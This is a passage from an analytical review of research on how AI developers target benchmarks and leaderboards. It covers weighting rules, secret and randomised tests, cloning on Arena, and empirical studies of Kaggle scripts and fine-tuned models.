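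A linear rule can induce any behaviour that a more elaborate rule can. By a standard result in linear programming, either some other mix of activities achieves at least the same progress as the desired mix with less effort, or progress on each feature can be assigned a value such that no other activity yields more total value per unit of effort. The evaluator uses those values to set the weights, adjusting for how fast each feature is still rising. Because returns diminish, a mix that no small change can improve is also the best overall.

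#### From homework to benchmarks

Suppose a unit of genuine research adds 2 points to each of two benchmarks, and a unit of targeted work adds 3 points to one of them. If returns are constant and the benchmark weights add up to 1, a unit of research raises the weighted score by 2, and a unit of targeted work raises it by 3 times the weight of its benchmark. The developer does only research as long as both weights are below ⅔. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it would put all its effort into targeting the first benchmark.

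If targeted work contributes 5 instead of 3, two benchmarks are no longer enough, because 0.8 units of targeted work can replace one unit of research. Adding a third benchmark with its own shortcut raises the amount needed to 1.2 units, and equal weights then make research the best choice. This works only if the shortcuts are different. If practice with multiple-choice questions contributes 3 to every benchmark, ⅔ of a unit of practice replaces one unit of research, however many multiple-choice benchmarks the designer adds.

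The developer's budget and how quickly returns diminish affect which weights are suitable, but not whether suitable weights exist. Suppose progress on the first benchmark has slowed until each contribution adds half as many points as on the second. With equal weights, the first benchmark now provides only a third of the incentive, and any further slowing would make it worthwhile to target the second. The designer would need to give the first benchmark more weight to keep the balance. But Esposito and Zhang argue that a benchmark most models have nearly mastered carries little information about which model is best, and this is a reason to give it less weight. A designer therefore can't always choose weights that are best both for balancing incentives and for identifying the best model.

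Gaming can be eliminated entirely in this model because research and targeted work feed into the same total for each benchmark, and returns diminish on that total. The first hour of targeted work therefore has no special advantage over the hundredth. In the square-root model of a single developer, each kind of effort had its own curve of diminishing returns, so no positive weight could deter all targeted work. Language models may be closer to the square-root model, since Wang and Heckel found that a little training in a task's format erased most of a large lead. Tune-before-test would then make the remaining targeted work easier to deter with weights.

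Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the evaluator knows how effort affects each feature, and they design the rule for one person. Developers with different shortcuts may need different weights. Suppose that one developer's work targeted at the first benchmark contributes 5 to that benchmark, and its work targeted at the second contributes 2.5 to that one. For another developer these numbers are reversed, and research still contributes 2 to each benchmark for both. The first developer does only research if the first benchmark's weight is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the other does only research if that weight is between 0.6 and 0.8, so a leaderboard with a single set of weights can't lead both to do only research.

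*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this approach to pass-or-fail decisions, where people want to pass with reasonably high probability rather than score as high as possible. A company that must pass a safety test before selling a model is closer to this case than to a competition for first place. The paper also covers people who don't fully understand the rule for passing.

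### How weights affect developers with different strengths

Haupt and colleagues assume all labs have the same training technology, but one lab may be much better at improving maths and another at improving creative writing. Raman and colleagues ask whether a shared leaderboard makes the models of developers with different strengths more alike.

They distinguish a model's overall level from its profile, meaning its relative strengths across categories. Two models have the same profile if one is better than the other by the same proportion in every category. Identical developers have an equilibrium in which their models have identical profiles, and similar developers end up with similar profiles if the equilibrium is stable enough. Developers with different strengths often specialise, as in the earlier example with maths and coding.

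In that example, weights can also affect which developers invest at all. With equal weights, each developer invests one unit in its speciality. If maths counts for 75%, there is an equilibrium in which the maths specialist invests 1.67 units and the coding specialist only 0.12. At 90%, the maths specialist invests about 2 units and the coding specialist stops investing. It never switches to maths, where its investment is only a quarter as productive. A designer who gives maths more weight to get everyone working on it may instead leave the maths specialist with less competition.

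Developers with different strengths can still produce similar models. Raman and colleagues construct a case in which two developers invest in completely different activities but end up with almost identical profiles, because each activity is that developer's best way to improve the more heavily weighted capability.

To see what has happened in practice, they examined Arena ratings for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap in overall rating between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Developers also tended to improve most where they were furthest behind. If a developer trailed the best rival by ten more points in one category, its next release gained 4.8 more points there on average.

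Some of that catching up could be noise, since a model whose rating was low by chance will tend to have a better-rated successor. Raman and colleagues tested for this and found that noise alone didn't explain the pattern.

Developers' profiles of strengths and weaknesses have not become uniform. After removing each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, Raman and colleagues found that pairs of developers were about as similar as random reshuffling would produce. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either stronger than expected in every quarter or weaker than expected in every quarter. Cohere, for example, consistently did well in creative writing. The differences grew at first but have been shrinking in more recent data.

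This is fairly good evidence that sharing a leaderboard hasn't made models interchangeable. It can't show whether the leaderboard caused models to catch up, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge, because developers would also want to fix weaknesses for their customers. Some of the measured convergence could also come from developers learning what Arena's voters like, which might make ratings converge faster than abilities.

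### Spending to change the weights

The models of item weighting assume a designer who wants what society wants. Esposito and Zhang point out that developers may try to influence the designer. In a short extension of their model, a developer can pay to increase the weight of items that suit its strengths. They conclude that developers have more incentive to do this when scores bring larger rewards and when the designer is easier to influence.

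The conclusion is plausible, but the equations don't quite imply it. In the model, the weights affect the benchmark's precision but not a developer's expected score, so influence over the weights would only change how noisy the score is. For the argument to hold, the score has to be a weighted average of results on different items.

With that change, the incentive to lobby is easy to calculate. Suppose one developer's model scores 80 in maths and 60 in coding, a rival's scores 60 and 80, and both categories have equal weight. Each model averages 70. Moving one percentage point of weight from coding to maths raises the first developer's average by 0.2 and lowers its rival's by 0.2, giving the first a lead of 0.4. If each point of lead is worth 1, and lobbying for a shift of ℓ percentage points costs ℓ²/50, the first developer pushes for a shift of 10 points towards maths. The rival pushes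 equally hard towards coding, so the weights don't change and neither gains a lead, though each has spent 2. If each point of lead is worth 2 instead, each spends 8.

A developer whose model is equally good at two skills gains nothing from changing their weights in a benchmark, so specialists gain the most from influencing the weights. Several specialists with the same strength can press for the same change and may succeed. Raman and colleagues found one cluster in which Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and maths, while OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to a different cluster. Developers in the same cluster would tend to share an interest in how much coding counts, though that doesn't mean any of them has lobbied to change it.

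Esposito and Zhang give no data on how much developers spend on influence. They suspect that developers mostly influence what a benchmark includes, which is harder to notice than a change in weights. A developer that funds or advises a benchmark can suggest domains where its models do well, leave out ways in which they tend to fail, or propose retiring items on which they do badly. Any of these can be reasonable, so outsiders would have trouble telling influence from good design. Esposito and Zhang recommend that designers publish their methods and procedures and stay independent of the companies they evaluate.

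Even an independent designer could face a milder version of the problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition often leaves a range of weights that would all deter gaming, such as anything between ⅓ and ⅔ in the example with two benchmarks. With the scores of 80 and 60, moving from one end of that range to the other would turn a lead of almost 7 points for the coding specialist into an equally large lead for the maths specialist. Because all the weights in the range encourage genuine work, the designer needs some other basis for choosing between them, and developers have good reason to argue over the choice.

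## Secret, random and repeated tests

Developers in the examples so far knew what the test would contain. An evaluator can also change how they split their effort by leaving them unsure about that.

Suppose a benchmark could use any of ten tasks. A unit of broad work on a model adds 2 points on every task, while a unit of preparation for one task adds 6 points on that task and nothing on the others. A developer that knows which task will appear does only preparation, because 6 is more than 2. If the evaluator will draw one task at random, a unit of preparation has a one in ten chance of adding 6 points, an average of 0.6, so the developer does only broad work. Preparation would again add more points than broad work only if the developer could narrow the possible tasks to one or two.

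The same uncertainty can stop a race for rank. In the earlier race with Ash, Birch could take first place, worth 10, by putting in about 4. If the test draws one of ten possible tasks at random, the same 4 gives Birch only a one-in-ten chance of first place. That chance is worth 1, which is less than Birch puts in.

Both results assume that preparing for one task doesn't help with the others. A random draw, like item weights, can't deter developers from using a shortcut that works on every task, such as practice with multiple-choice questions.

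An evaluator that publishes all ten tasks and averages the results gives a developer the same incentive as the random draw, since a 6-point gain on one task raises the average by 0.6. Drawing one task requires less testing but gives a noisier score. Gordienko and colleagues study how well a large public suite resists targeting. They treat each task as a voter and ask how many a developer must "bribe", by training on them, to put its model first. They prove that finding the smallest such set of tasks is computationally hard in the worst case. This offers limited protection, because a developer can use a larger set as long as it has the resources to train on it.

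### Hiding the pool of tasks

Secrecy is more useful when the evaluator has only a few of the tasks that matter. If it has two of the ten and publishes both, a unit of preparation for either is worth 3 points on average, which is more than broad work is worth. This is still true if the evaluator announces that it will choose between the two at random. But if the developer doesn't know which two tasks the evaluator has, and thinks all ten are equally likely, a unit of preparation is worth 0.6 points again. The developer then does broad work, which also improves its model on the eight tasks that the evaluator couldn't have tested.

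Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, build a theory on this idea. The evaluator first announces how it will draw tasks and compute a score. The developer then chooses a model, and the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the result. The developer wants the highest expected score, while the evaluator wants the best average performance across all tasks that matter to society, weighted by importance. However, the evaluator can test only tasks it knows about. In this theory, any gain on a task is a real gain, so the danger is a model with narrow abilities rather than one with memorised answers.

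If the evaluator's tasks leave something out, no fixed, published test can guarantee the best outcome, because the missing tasks might be ones that the developer's best response neglects. With a single task drawn in secret, the developer instead maximises its average score over the tasks it thinks might come up. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

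4*B* · TV.

*B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that would have to move to make the developer's beliefs match the tasks' true importance.

Suppose ten tasks are equally important, but the developer rules out two and considers the other eight equally likely. Then TV is 0.2, and if scores run from 0 to 100, the bound is 80 points, which is a weak guarantee because no loss can exceed 100. A tighter version of the same argument gives 2*B* · TV, or 40 points, and the actual loss would usually be much smaller. Both bounds fall to zero when the developer's beliefs match what society needs.

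The condition is about what matters to society, and a developer with accurate beliefs about the evaluator may not meet it. If the developer correctly worked out that the evaluator has only two tasks, it would prepare for just those two. The method works best on a developer that knows users' needs well and overestimates the evaluator. Truong and colleagues point out that leading developers are well informed and build demanding tests of their own. But those developers also have the means to study an evaluator closely, and a developer won't prepare for a task it has never thought of.

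### What repeated tests give away

Leaderboards test new models again and again, and each round can reveal something about the pool. An evaluator could limit this by using very few tasks per round, but the scores would then be noisy. If a model's scores vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, a score from one task has an error of 20, while an average over ten tasks from a pool of 90 has an error of about 6. (Comparisons between models suffer less if they all face the same tasks, because a hard draw lowers everyone's score.)

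Truong and colleagues describe this trade-off with two formulas. If the evaluator uses *k* tasks per round and *k* is small compared with the pool, the variance of the score is about σ²/*k*, where σ² is the variance across tasks. After *t* rounds, the developer has seen *kt* tasks, and the bound on society's loss is

4*B* · *kt*/(*kt* + *N*),

where *N* is the number of tasks that exist. The fraction is the weight the developer gives to what it has seen, rather than to its original beliefs. With 400 tasks and ten per round, it reaches 20% after ten rounds and 50% after 40. With one task per round, it is only 2.4% after ten.

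These figures assume that the developer's original beliefs carry as much weight as *N* observations. A more suspicious developer would learn faster. This kind of leakage does harm only if the pool is unrepresentative. If the evaluator drew tasks in proportion to their importance, a developer that knew this would still train for the right mix, although it could memorise answers if the evaluator reused questions.

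#### Renewing the pool

As a remedy, Truong and colleagues propose to keep widening the pool with outside feedback, such as incident reports, coverage audits and user complaints. In each round of their model, the evaluator discovers a gap, with larger gaps more likely to be found, and gives a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks near that gap. Complaints would produce this pattern if users tried all kinds of tasks and complained in proportion to how badly a model failed. Real users are probably less helpful, since they may miss subtle errors or stop using a model for a task without telling anyone.

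Renewal also makes what developers have learned go out of date. With 400 tasks and ten per round, the weight they give to past tests settles at about 71% if ρ is 0.01 and 20% if ρ is 0.1.

At ρ = 0.1, only 12% of the pool's original bias remains after 20 rounds. Truong and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can eventually restore good incentives, but their theorem supports a weaker claim, because the bound includes an error that persists however many rounds pass. According to the proof, this error vanishes only if each correction is broad enough to match everything society cares about. A correction aimed at one gap would be too narrow.

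#### The MMLU-Pro experiment

Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question draws on each of eight underlying skills. They built a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew 90 of them, which drew on only four of the skills. A simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight.

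In a single round, publishing more of the 90 tasks never got the developer to work on the four missing skills. When the evaluator drew one task in secret, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best outcome for society. If all eight skills mattered equally and scores rose in proportion to skill, a developer that covered only four would deliver 71% of the best possible value.

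Over 200 rounds without renewal, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With renewal, the loss peaked and then declined. Depending on *k* and ρ, the total loss ranged from less than 0.1 to more than 7, on a scale where a perfect score in one round is about 1. The loss was largest when the evaluator used many tasks and renewed them slowly. Truong and colleagues note that many public benchmarks operate this way. Faster renewal may be hard, since HELM, Stanford's public benchmark suite, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

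Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but it matched the simulation poorly. It gave 9.7 tasks for ρ = 0.01 and 11.5 for ρ = 0.1, while the best numbers in the simulation were 3 and 34. They say that a wide range of choices did almost equally well at ρ = 0.1. The calculation also sets the standard deviation σ to √2, although scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. With σ at 0.5, the formula gives between one and four tasks.

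This experiment uses real questions and answers, but the developer is simulated and has the broad beliefs that the theory requires. The experiment does not show whether real developers have such beliefs, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs are not always measurable.

### Which parts of a benchmark to publish

In a companion paper, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public, as with the SAT, the American college admissions test. The content includes the questions, the answer key and the rules for marking answers and combining results. The design consists of the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that the test measures it.

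Their case studies suggest what developers can learn and exploit under different rules.

| What the evaluator discloses | What developers can learn | What developers can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| **Content and design (HELM)** | Exactly where and how a model fails | The questions, their format and the scoring rule |
| **Mainly the design (SAT, US government face-recognition tests)** | Which abilities count, and why | The announced types of task |
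| **Little of either (Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards)** | Broad strengths and weaknesses | Any questions they record during testing |
| **Past votes and the rating formula, but not future prompts (Arena)** | What voters prefer | Voters' tastes, and the choice of which models to release |

The case for hiding questions is strong. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. Questions are harder to keep secret when testing AI models than when testing students, because an evaluator testing a closed model has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the developer can record it. A hidden question may therefore be safe only until its first use, so Truong and colleagues advise evaluators to keep replacing questions. SEAL can also exclude models whose developers may already have seen the prompts.

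If a test's design is public, developers still know what kind of task to train for. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) raises the same problem with benchmarks that have one public and one private set of questions, since developers can tailor a model to the task by practising on the public set. It adds that closed tests don't prevent selective submission.

The method in *Strategic Evaluation* needs more secrecy than the companion paper recommends, because developers have to be unsure which tasks count. The two proposals are compatible if the published design is broad, such as "the work of a junior lawyer", and the evaluator hides which parts of that work it can test. The companion paper is unclear about whether to disclose scoring rules. It classes them as content, which should be private, but elsewhere recommends disclosing scoring methods.

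Truong and colleagues describe mixed findings from earlier research on secrecy. Ederer, Holden and Meyer showed that an employer can do better by choosing at random between two sets of weights than by announcing one, if employees dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the employer does. Their dislike of risk matters because an employee who cared only about average pay would treat a coin toss between two measures like an equal weighting of both. Other researchers found that secrecy can backfire when the evaluator misjudges what people believe about a hidden rule, or when some groups can pool more information about it than others. Large AI developers would presumably learn more about a hidden rule from their scores than small ones, because they submit many models.

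Outsiders also have to trust a secret test. Scale AI both ranks models and supplies training data to developers, so its clients' data could resemble its hidden tests even if nobody intended that.

### Entering a model more than once

Random tests can give a developer a reason to enter several models. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, a model with equal strength in eight skills scores about 0.35 on a task that uses only one of them, while a specialist in that skill scores 1. If a developer could enter eight specialists, one for each skill, and promote the one that matched the randomly chosen task, it would always score 1, and random testing would no longer reward balanced models.

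Entering the same model repeatedly can also help a developer, because some entries will get luckier ratings than others. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, by Hays, Li and colleagues, analyses this for leaderboards based on votes. Each model has a fixed quality, and its chance of winning a vote depends on the difference between its quality and its opponent's. The number of votes is limited, so ratings contain random error.

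Submitting another copy of a model, or clone, gives a developer another chance at a high rating. The clone also changes the competition that every other model faces, which can help or hurt the developer, but this effect is small when there are many models and votes. Hays and colleagues prove that, in that case, another clone always benefits a developer whose model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first in a ranking the developer values.

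If ten developers have equally good models and enter one each, each has a 10% chance of first place. A developer that enters five copies raises its chance to 5/14, or 36%. If all ten do the same, each again has a 10% chance, but the site now has 1,225 pairs of models to compare instead of 45. If the total number of votes stays the same, each pair gets about 1/27 as many, and the ratings become much noisier.

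Hays and colleagues simulated cloning with ratings that Arena published on 1 January 2026, treating them as the models' true qualities. For some models, a single clone improved the best rank by about eight places on average in the Expert, Multiturn and Coding rankings, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes. The gains were much smaller in the general text ranking, which had more votes per pair. The gains also mostly disappeared for the top models, which have little room to rise and fewer close rivals. Cloning therefore seems to threaten rankings in the middle of a leaderboard more than the contest for overall first place.

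#### Making developers pick a winner

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer must rank its own models, and no model can get a higher final rating than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two identical models, which by chance get ratings of 1500 and 1510. If the developer ranked the 1510 model first, both ratings stand; otherwise, both models get 1500.

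The developer's best rating is thus always that of the model it put first, and it can't know in advance which copy will score higher by luck. If rating errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five points, the better rating of two copies is on average 2.8 points too high under the current rule, while the average error under the new rule is zero. In the simulations, cloning gained developers almost nothing on average, though a few models still rose by up to about two places because the clone changed the competition.

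If developers rank their models correctly, the largest error in the ratings can't increase, but developers may not want to do so. Suppose a developer has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight model that could come first among open-weight models. If the developer truthfully ranks the closed model higher, an unlucky low rating for that model would also pull down the open-weight one. Applying the rule separately within each leaderboard solves this problem, although the same two models could then appear in different orders on different leaderboards.

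The problem is harder on real leaderboards, where models arrive one at a time. A developer could enter a clone, see its rating, then enter another ranked above the first, and repeat until one got lucky. Hays and colleagues leave this to future work. Their rule also isn't meant to deter benchmark-targeted training. It removes only the reward for luck across copies, so a model trained to suit voters' tastes would keep its advantage.

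### A simulated market that learns from scores

Developers can also learn about a hidden test from their own results. Dave and colleagues include this in their simulated market, which has six developers and 51 customer groups. It runs for 40 monthly rounds, and the number of benchmarks eventually reaches 13. Each model has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and communication. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus noise, and the developers don't know the exact weights.

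Each developer starts with a rough estimate of the weights and predicts its score. If the score is higher than predicted, the developer shifts its estimate towards the abilities where its model is strongest. It then bases its research on both this estimate and its customers' needs, with the estimate counting four times as much.

Dave and colleagues give two conditions for gaming to emerge. Benchmarks must weight abilities differently from customers, and developers must learn from their prediction errors that work aimed at benchmarks raises scores faster than work aimed at customers. They measure gaming as a benchmark's published score minus the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most resemble that benchmark. All training in the simulation raises real abilities, so this gap can appear without anyone memorising answers. As in *Strategic Evaluation*, it results from which abilities developers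 choose to improve.

The researchers then compared a market in which every benchmark was public with one in which every benchmark was private. When language models made the developers' decisions, making the benchmarks private shrank the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. When the developers followed fixed rules instead, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

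Clinical Reasoning illustrates how secrecy can make a score more misleading. Its public version mostly tests knowledge, but the private version gives more weight to reasoning, which developers had improved more because other benchmarks rewarded it. If a model's reasoning is 0.8 and its knowledge is 0.6, moving 10% of the total weight from knowledge to reasoning raises its score by 0.02, even though customers get the same model.

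#### What the researchers built in

Much of this follows from how Dave and colleagues represent privacy. In their simulation, a private benchmark has different weights from its public version, reports scores only every three rounds and may be noisier. When they gave private benchmarks the same weights as public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. When they scored the same final models under both sets of weights, the change in weights explained 93% to 96% of the change in the gaps in the rule-based runs. Privacy therefore mostly changed what the benchmarks measured and barely affected what developers worked on, so the results are weak evidence on whether secret tests redirect effort.

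The researchers also built in the first condition for gaming. Across the 13 benchmarks, reasoning gets about 26% of the weight but makes up only 18% of customers' needs, while communication gets 17% of the weight and initially makes up 27% of needs. The developers only partly discover the second condition for themselves, because the four-to-one ratio is fixed and even a developer run by a language model can't decide to put its customers first.

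The pattern of abilities that developers built up over time did emerge, and it determined where privacy helped. Calculations based on the models' starting abilities predict the wrong direction of change on three of the 13 benchmarks. The pattern also depended on which benchmarks came first. When the initial set included a test of specialist knowledge, the gaps for Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs, but the gap for Instruction Following always did.

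## What data show about how developers divide their effort

Programmers decide how a simulated developer divides its effort. The Qwen2.5 training runs and the cost estimates for benchmark items measured what effort would achieve, not how much effort any developer chose to make. Evidence about real choices is scarcer, and the most direct comes from Kaggle, where some contestants publish their code.

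### Counting techniques in Kaggle scripts

For the September version of their paper, Qiu and colleagues collected about 1,350 scripts from 28 Kaggle contests. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, divided each script into operations, such as filling in missing values or fitting a model, and labelled each one creative or mechanistic. The researchers then compared expert contestants with the rest.

| Techniques per script | Non-experts | Experts | Experts compared with others in the same contest |
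|---|---|---|---|
| **Creative** | 0.85 | 1.87 | 0.41 more |
| **Mechanistic** | 12.92 | 15.95 | 0.07 fewer (not significant) |

Experts' scripts contain more creative and mechanistic techniques, but much of the difference comes from which contests experts enter. Among people in the same contest, the gap in creative techniques shrinks from 1.02 to 0.41 (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 0.7), and the gap in mechanistic techniques disappears. Experts' final scores were also 3.6 points higher, on a scale where guessing gives 50 and a perfect model gets 100. That comparison covers 46,766 entries, most without public code.

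Experts did more creative work, which fits the contest model. Their higher scores fit it too, but almost any theory would predict those. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that the slightly lower count of mechanistic techniques agrees with their prediction that such work declines with skill. But the difference is only 0.07, with a standard error of 0.72, so it is no evidence either way.

The model's central assumption is that skill raises the return to creative work but not to mechanistic work. To test it, Qiu and colleagues related final scores to the number of techniques of each kind. For non-experts, each creative technique is associated with a score 0.86 points higher, and each mechanistic technique with a score 0.05 points higher. For experts, the creative figure is 0.44 points higher than for non-experts, which is significant only at the 10% level, and the mechanistic figure is 0.03 points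 higher, which isn't significant. In percentage terms, however, experts' return is 59% higher for mechanistic work and 52% higher for creative work. With only 126 observations of experts, the data are compatible with experts getting anything from almost nothing to three times as much as non-experts from mechanistic work. This uncertainty matters because the model predicts that experts put more of any given amount of effort into creative work than non-experts do, but both groups would divide it in the same way if skill raised both returns by the same proportion.

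#### Techniques are not hours

The number of techniques is a poor measure of effort, because filling in missing values takes one line of code, while finding a useful new way to represent the data may take days. The one-developer model allows a rough estimate of effort, since it implies that a contestant who does both kinds of work should get the same return from the last hour of each. If a creative technique adds 17 times as many points as a mechanistic one, as these correlations suggest, it should take about 17 times as long. On that assumption, slightly more than half of the average contestant's effort is creative, although only 7% of the techniques are.

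The labels are also unreliable. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, rechecked the techniques that the first model had labelled creative and agreed with 63.2% of those labels. Qiu and colleagues used the stronger model's label wherever the two disagreed. The check covered only techniques labelled creative, so any creative techniques that the first model had mislabelled as mechanistic stayed in the mechanistic count. If 3% of the mechanistic labels were wrong, each script would contain on average another 0.4 creative techniques, which is as large as the difference between experts and non-experts.

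Only 3% of entries have public code, and the contestants who share it aren't typical. Experts wrote almost 10% of the public scripts but make up less than 5% of contestants. Some contestants also build on scripts that others have shared, so a creative technique in a script may not reflect the submitter's own creative effort.

#### Mechanistic work and gaming

Kaggle calculates final scores on data that it withholds from contestants. If mechanistic techniques raise those scores, they make a model better at predicting new cases from the same source, which is at least part of what the organiser wants. Benchmark-targeted effort in the strict sense would instead appear as a gap between a contestant's public leaderboard score during the contest and their final score.

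The winner of the heart-disease contest found that his highest validation scores came from fitting quirks of one split of the data, so he submitted a version with a slightly lower score. Qiu and colleagues count this restraint as creative, but a language model that labels individual lines of code would probably miss it.

The study can't test manipulation as Qiu and colleagues define it, because their definition requires a baseline without a contest, and every script in the sample comes from a contest. A proper test would give similar people the same prediction task, offer prizes to only some of them, and record how they spent their time.

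The April version tried to measure the effect of prizes. It used no code, and treated a steady rise in a contestant's successive scores as a sign of creative effort, although patient tuning would also produce one. Scores appeared to be higher in contests with larger prizes. But the regression also included a separate constant for each contest, and a prize doesn't vary within a contest, so it could show only whether prizes mattered more to some types of contestant than to others. With an extra $10,000 in prize money, the third skill group's lead over the first was about half a point smaller. The September version drops these tests, so it has no direct evidence for its advice about steeper prizes.

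### Language models that practised the task

Developers of language models rarely publish their training code, but some describe their methods in technical reports. Around the end of 2023, these reports began to mention practices that bring training closer to the tests. For example, Qwen's developers added instruction data to the initial training, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly by benchmark results.

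Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this change to estimate how much such training affects scores. They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same training compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K. After this, the newer models' advantage was small and statistically insignificant.

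A further experiment reproduced the advantage by fine-tuning only the older models on practice data. These models gained a lead over untreated copies similar to that of new models over old ones. Fine-tuning both groups removed the lead again.

For MMLU, the clearest evidence about what the newer models had learned comes from changing the test's format. The usual test lists four lettered options. When the researchers instead measured which answer a model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the newer models had no significant advantage. On HellaSwag and ARC, newer models had no lead in the original format, but gained a large one when the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple choice without knowing more, and memorised answers would not explain this pattern.

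The 19 points on GSM8K are harder to interpret. Practising hundreds of thousands of maths problems could teach a model some maths, so equal fine-tuning may have given the older models a real skill that the newer ones already had. Users who don't fine-tune a model benefit if it already has that skill. The comparison also holds training compute constant, so it doesn't count savings in running costs. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B after similar amounts of training compute, but it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth as many parameters.

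Unequal preparation also affected rankings. After equal fine-tuning, models moved an average of 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. Later work that applied equal training to 61 open-weight models and to maths models tuned for reasoning also found that much of the difference between published scores reflected preparation. All of these studies used open-weight models, so they provide little evidence about the closed models at the top of current leaderboards.

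### Private variants on Arena

Outsiders can sometimes observe what developers do on Arena as well as how they score. Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta tested 27 variants in private, the most of any developer, and Google, OpenAI and Amazon also tested heavily in private. Arena didn't require developers to publish every variant's score.

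Some of these variants may simply have been candidates for release that Meta wanted users to try. But if they were equally capable and Meta published only the best score, the five-point measurement error from the earlier example would make that score about 10 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result and suggest limiting developers to, for example, three variants at a time. If developers could still hide results, a limit of three would reduce the average overstatement to about 4 points.

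Arena's operators disputed the criticism, arguing that private testing was open to every developer, so one that tested more had simply made more use of it. LayerLens' *The Great AI Benchmark Mirage*, an article from a company that sells model evaluations, describes this reply as a pragmatic defence. The reply is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, but it doesn't answer the statistical point, since the best of many noisy ratings is still too high even if everyone is free to collect many.

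Developers also receive data from Arena. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it by Singh and colleagues' estimate, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. To find out what such data are worth, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing more and more of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts. This measures the return to Arena-specific training, not how much of it any developer does. Because ArenaHard resembles the training data, it also can't show whether the model became more useful elsewhere. (Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclose that their own experience there prompted the study.)

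Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Such selective reporting takes little effort compared with training a model. They also discuss FrontierMath, a difficult maths benchmark that OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create. The two organisations kept the arrangement private until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. OpenAI therefore had an opportunity to target the benchmark, but the episode doesn't show that it did so. Branford and Kraft consider widespread intentional misconduct hard, if not impossible, to prove.

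### A test that found no significant gaming

If developers work hard on particular benchmarks, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found no statistically significant effect. Three of the five researchers worked at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

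Their method puts models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

σ(α_*b*(*C_m* − *D_b*)),

where *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, α_*b* sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. By this measure, the most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

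To test for gaming, Ho and colleagues classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be similarly difficult, and estimated capabilities once from nine optimized-for benchmarks and once from ten others. The capability scale has no natural zero, so each pair of estimates shared one benchmark as an anchor, and they repeated the comparison with different anchors.

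On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicised benchmarks, which is two to three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor. Random divisions often produced differences this large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22.

#### What the test could have missed

Those p-values also give a rough idea of how sensitive the test was. If the differences from random divisions are approximately normal, a p-value of 0.22 for a difference of 0.12 implies a standard error of 0.10 if the test is two-sided or 0.16 if it is one-sided. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the true difference would have to be about 0.27 units in the two-sided case or 0.39 in the one-sided case, equivalent to six to eight months of progress. The top ten models were all within about 0.2 units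 of one another. The result is therefore compatible with no gaming, but also with enough gaming to change the order of the top models.

The test also can't detect gaming that helps every model equally, and more data wouldn't change that. Suppose a model has a capability of 2 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, so the model scores 50%. If every developer then trains for the benchmark until its model performs there as if it were 0.4 units more capable, this model's score rises to 60%. The formula fits the new scores just as well with a capability of 2 and a difficulty of 1.6, so the inflation looks the same as an easier benchmark. The anchor doesn't help, because the same anchor scores go into both estimates. If some models are gamed more than others, the test can detect only the difference, and averaging over all models makes even that harder to detect.

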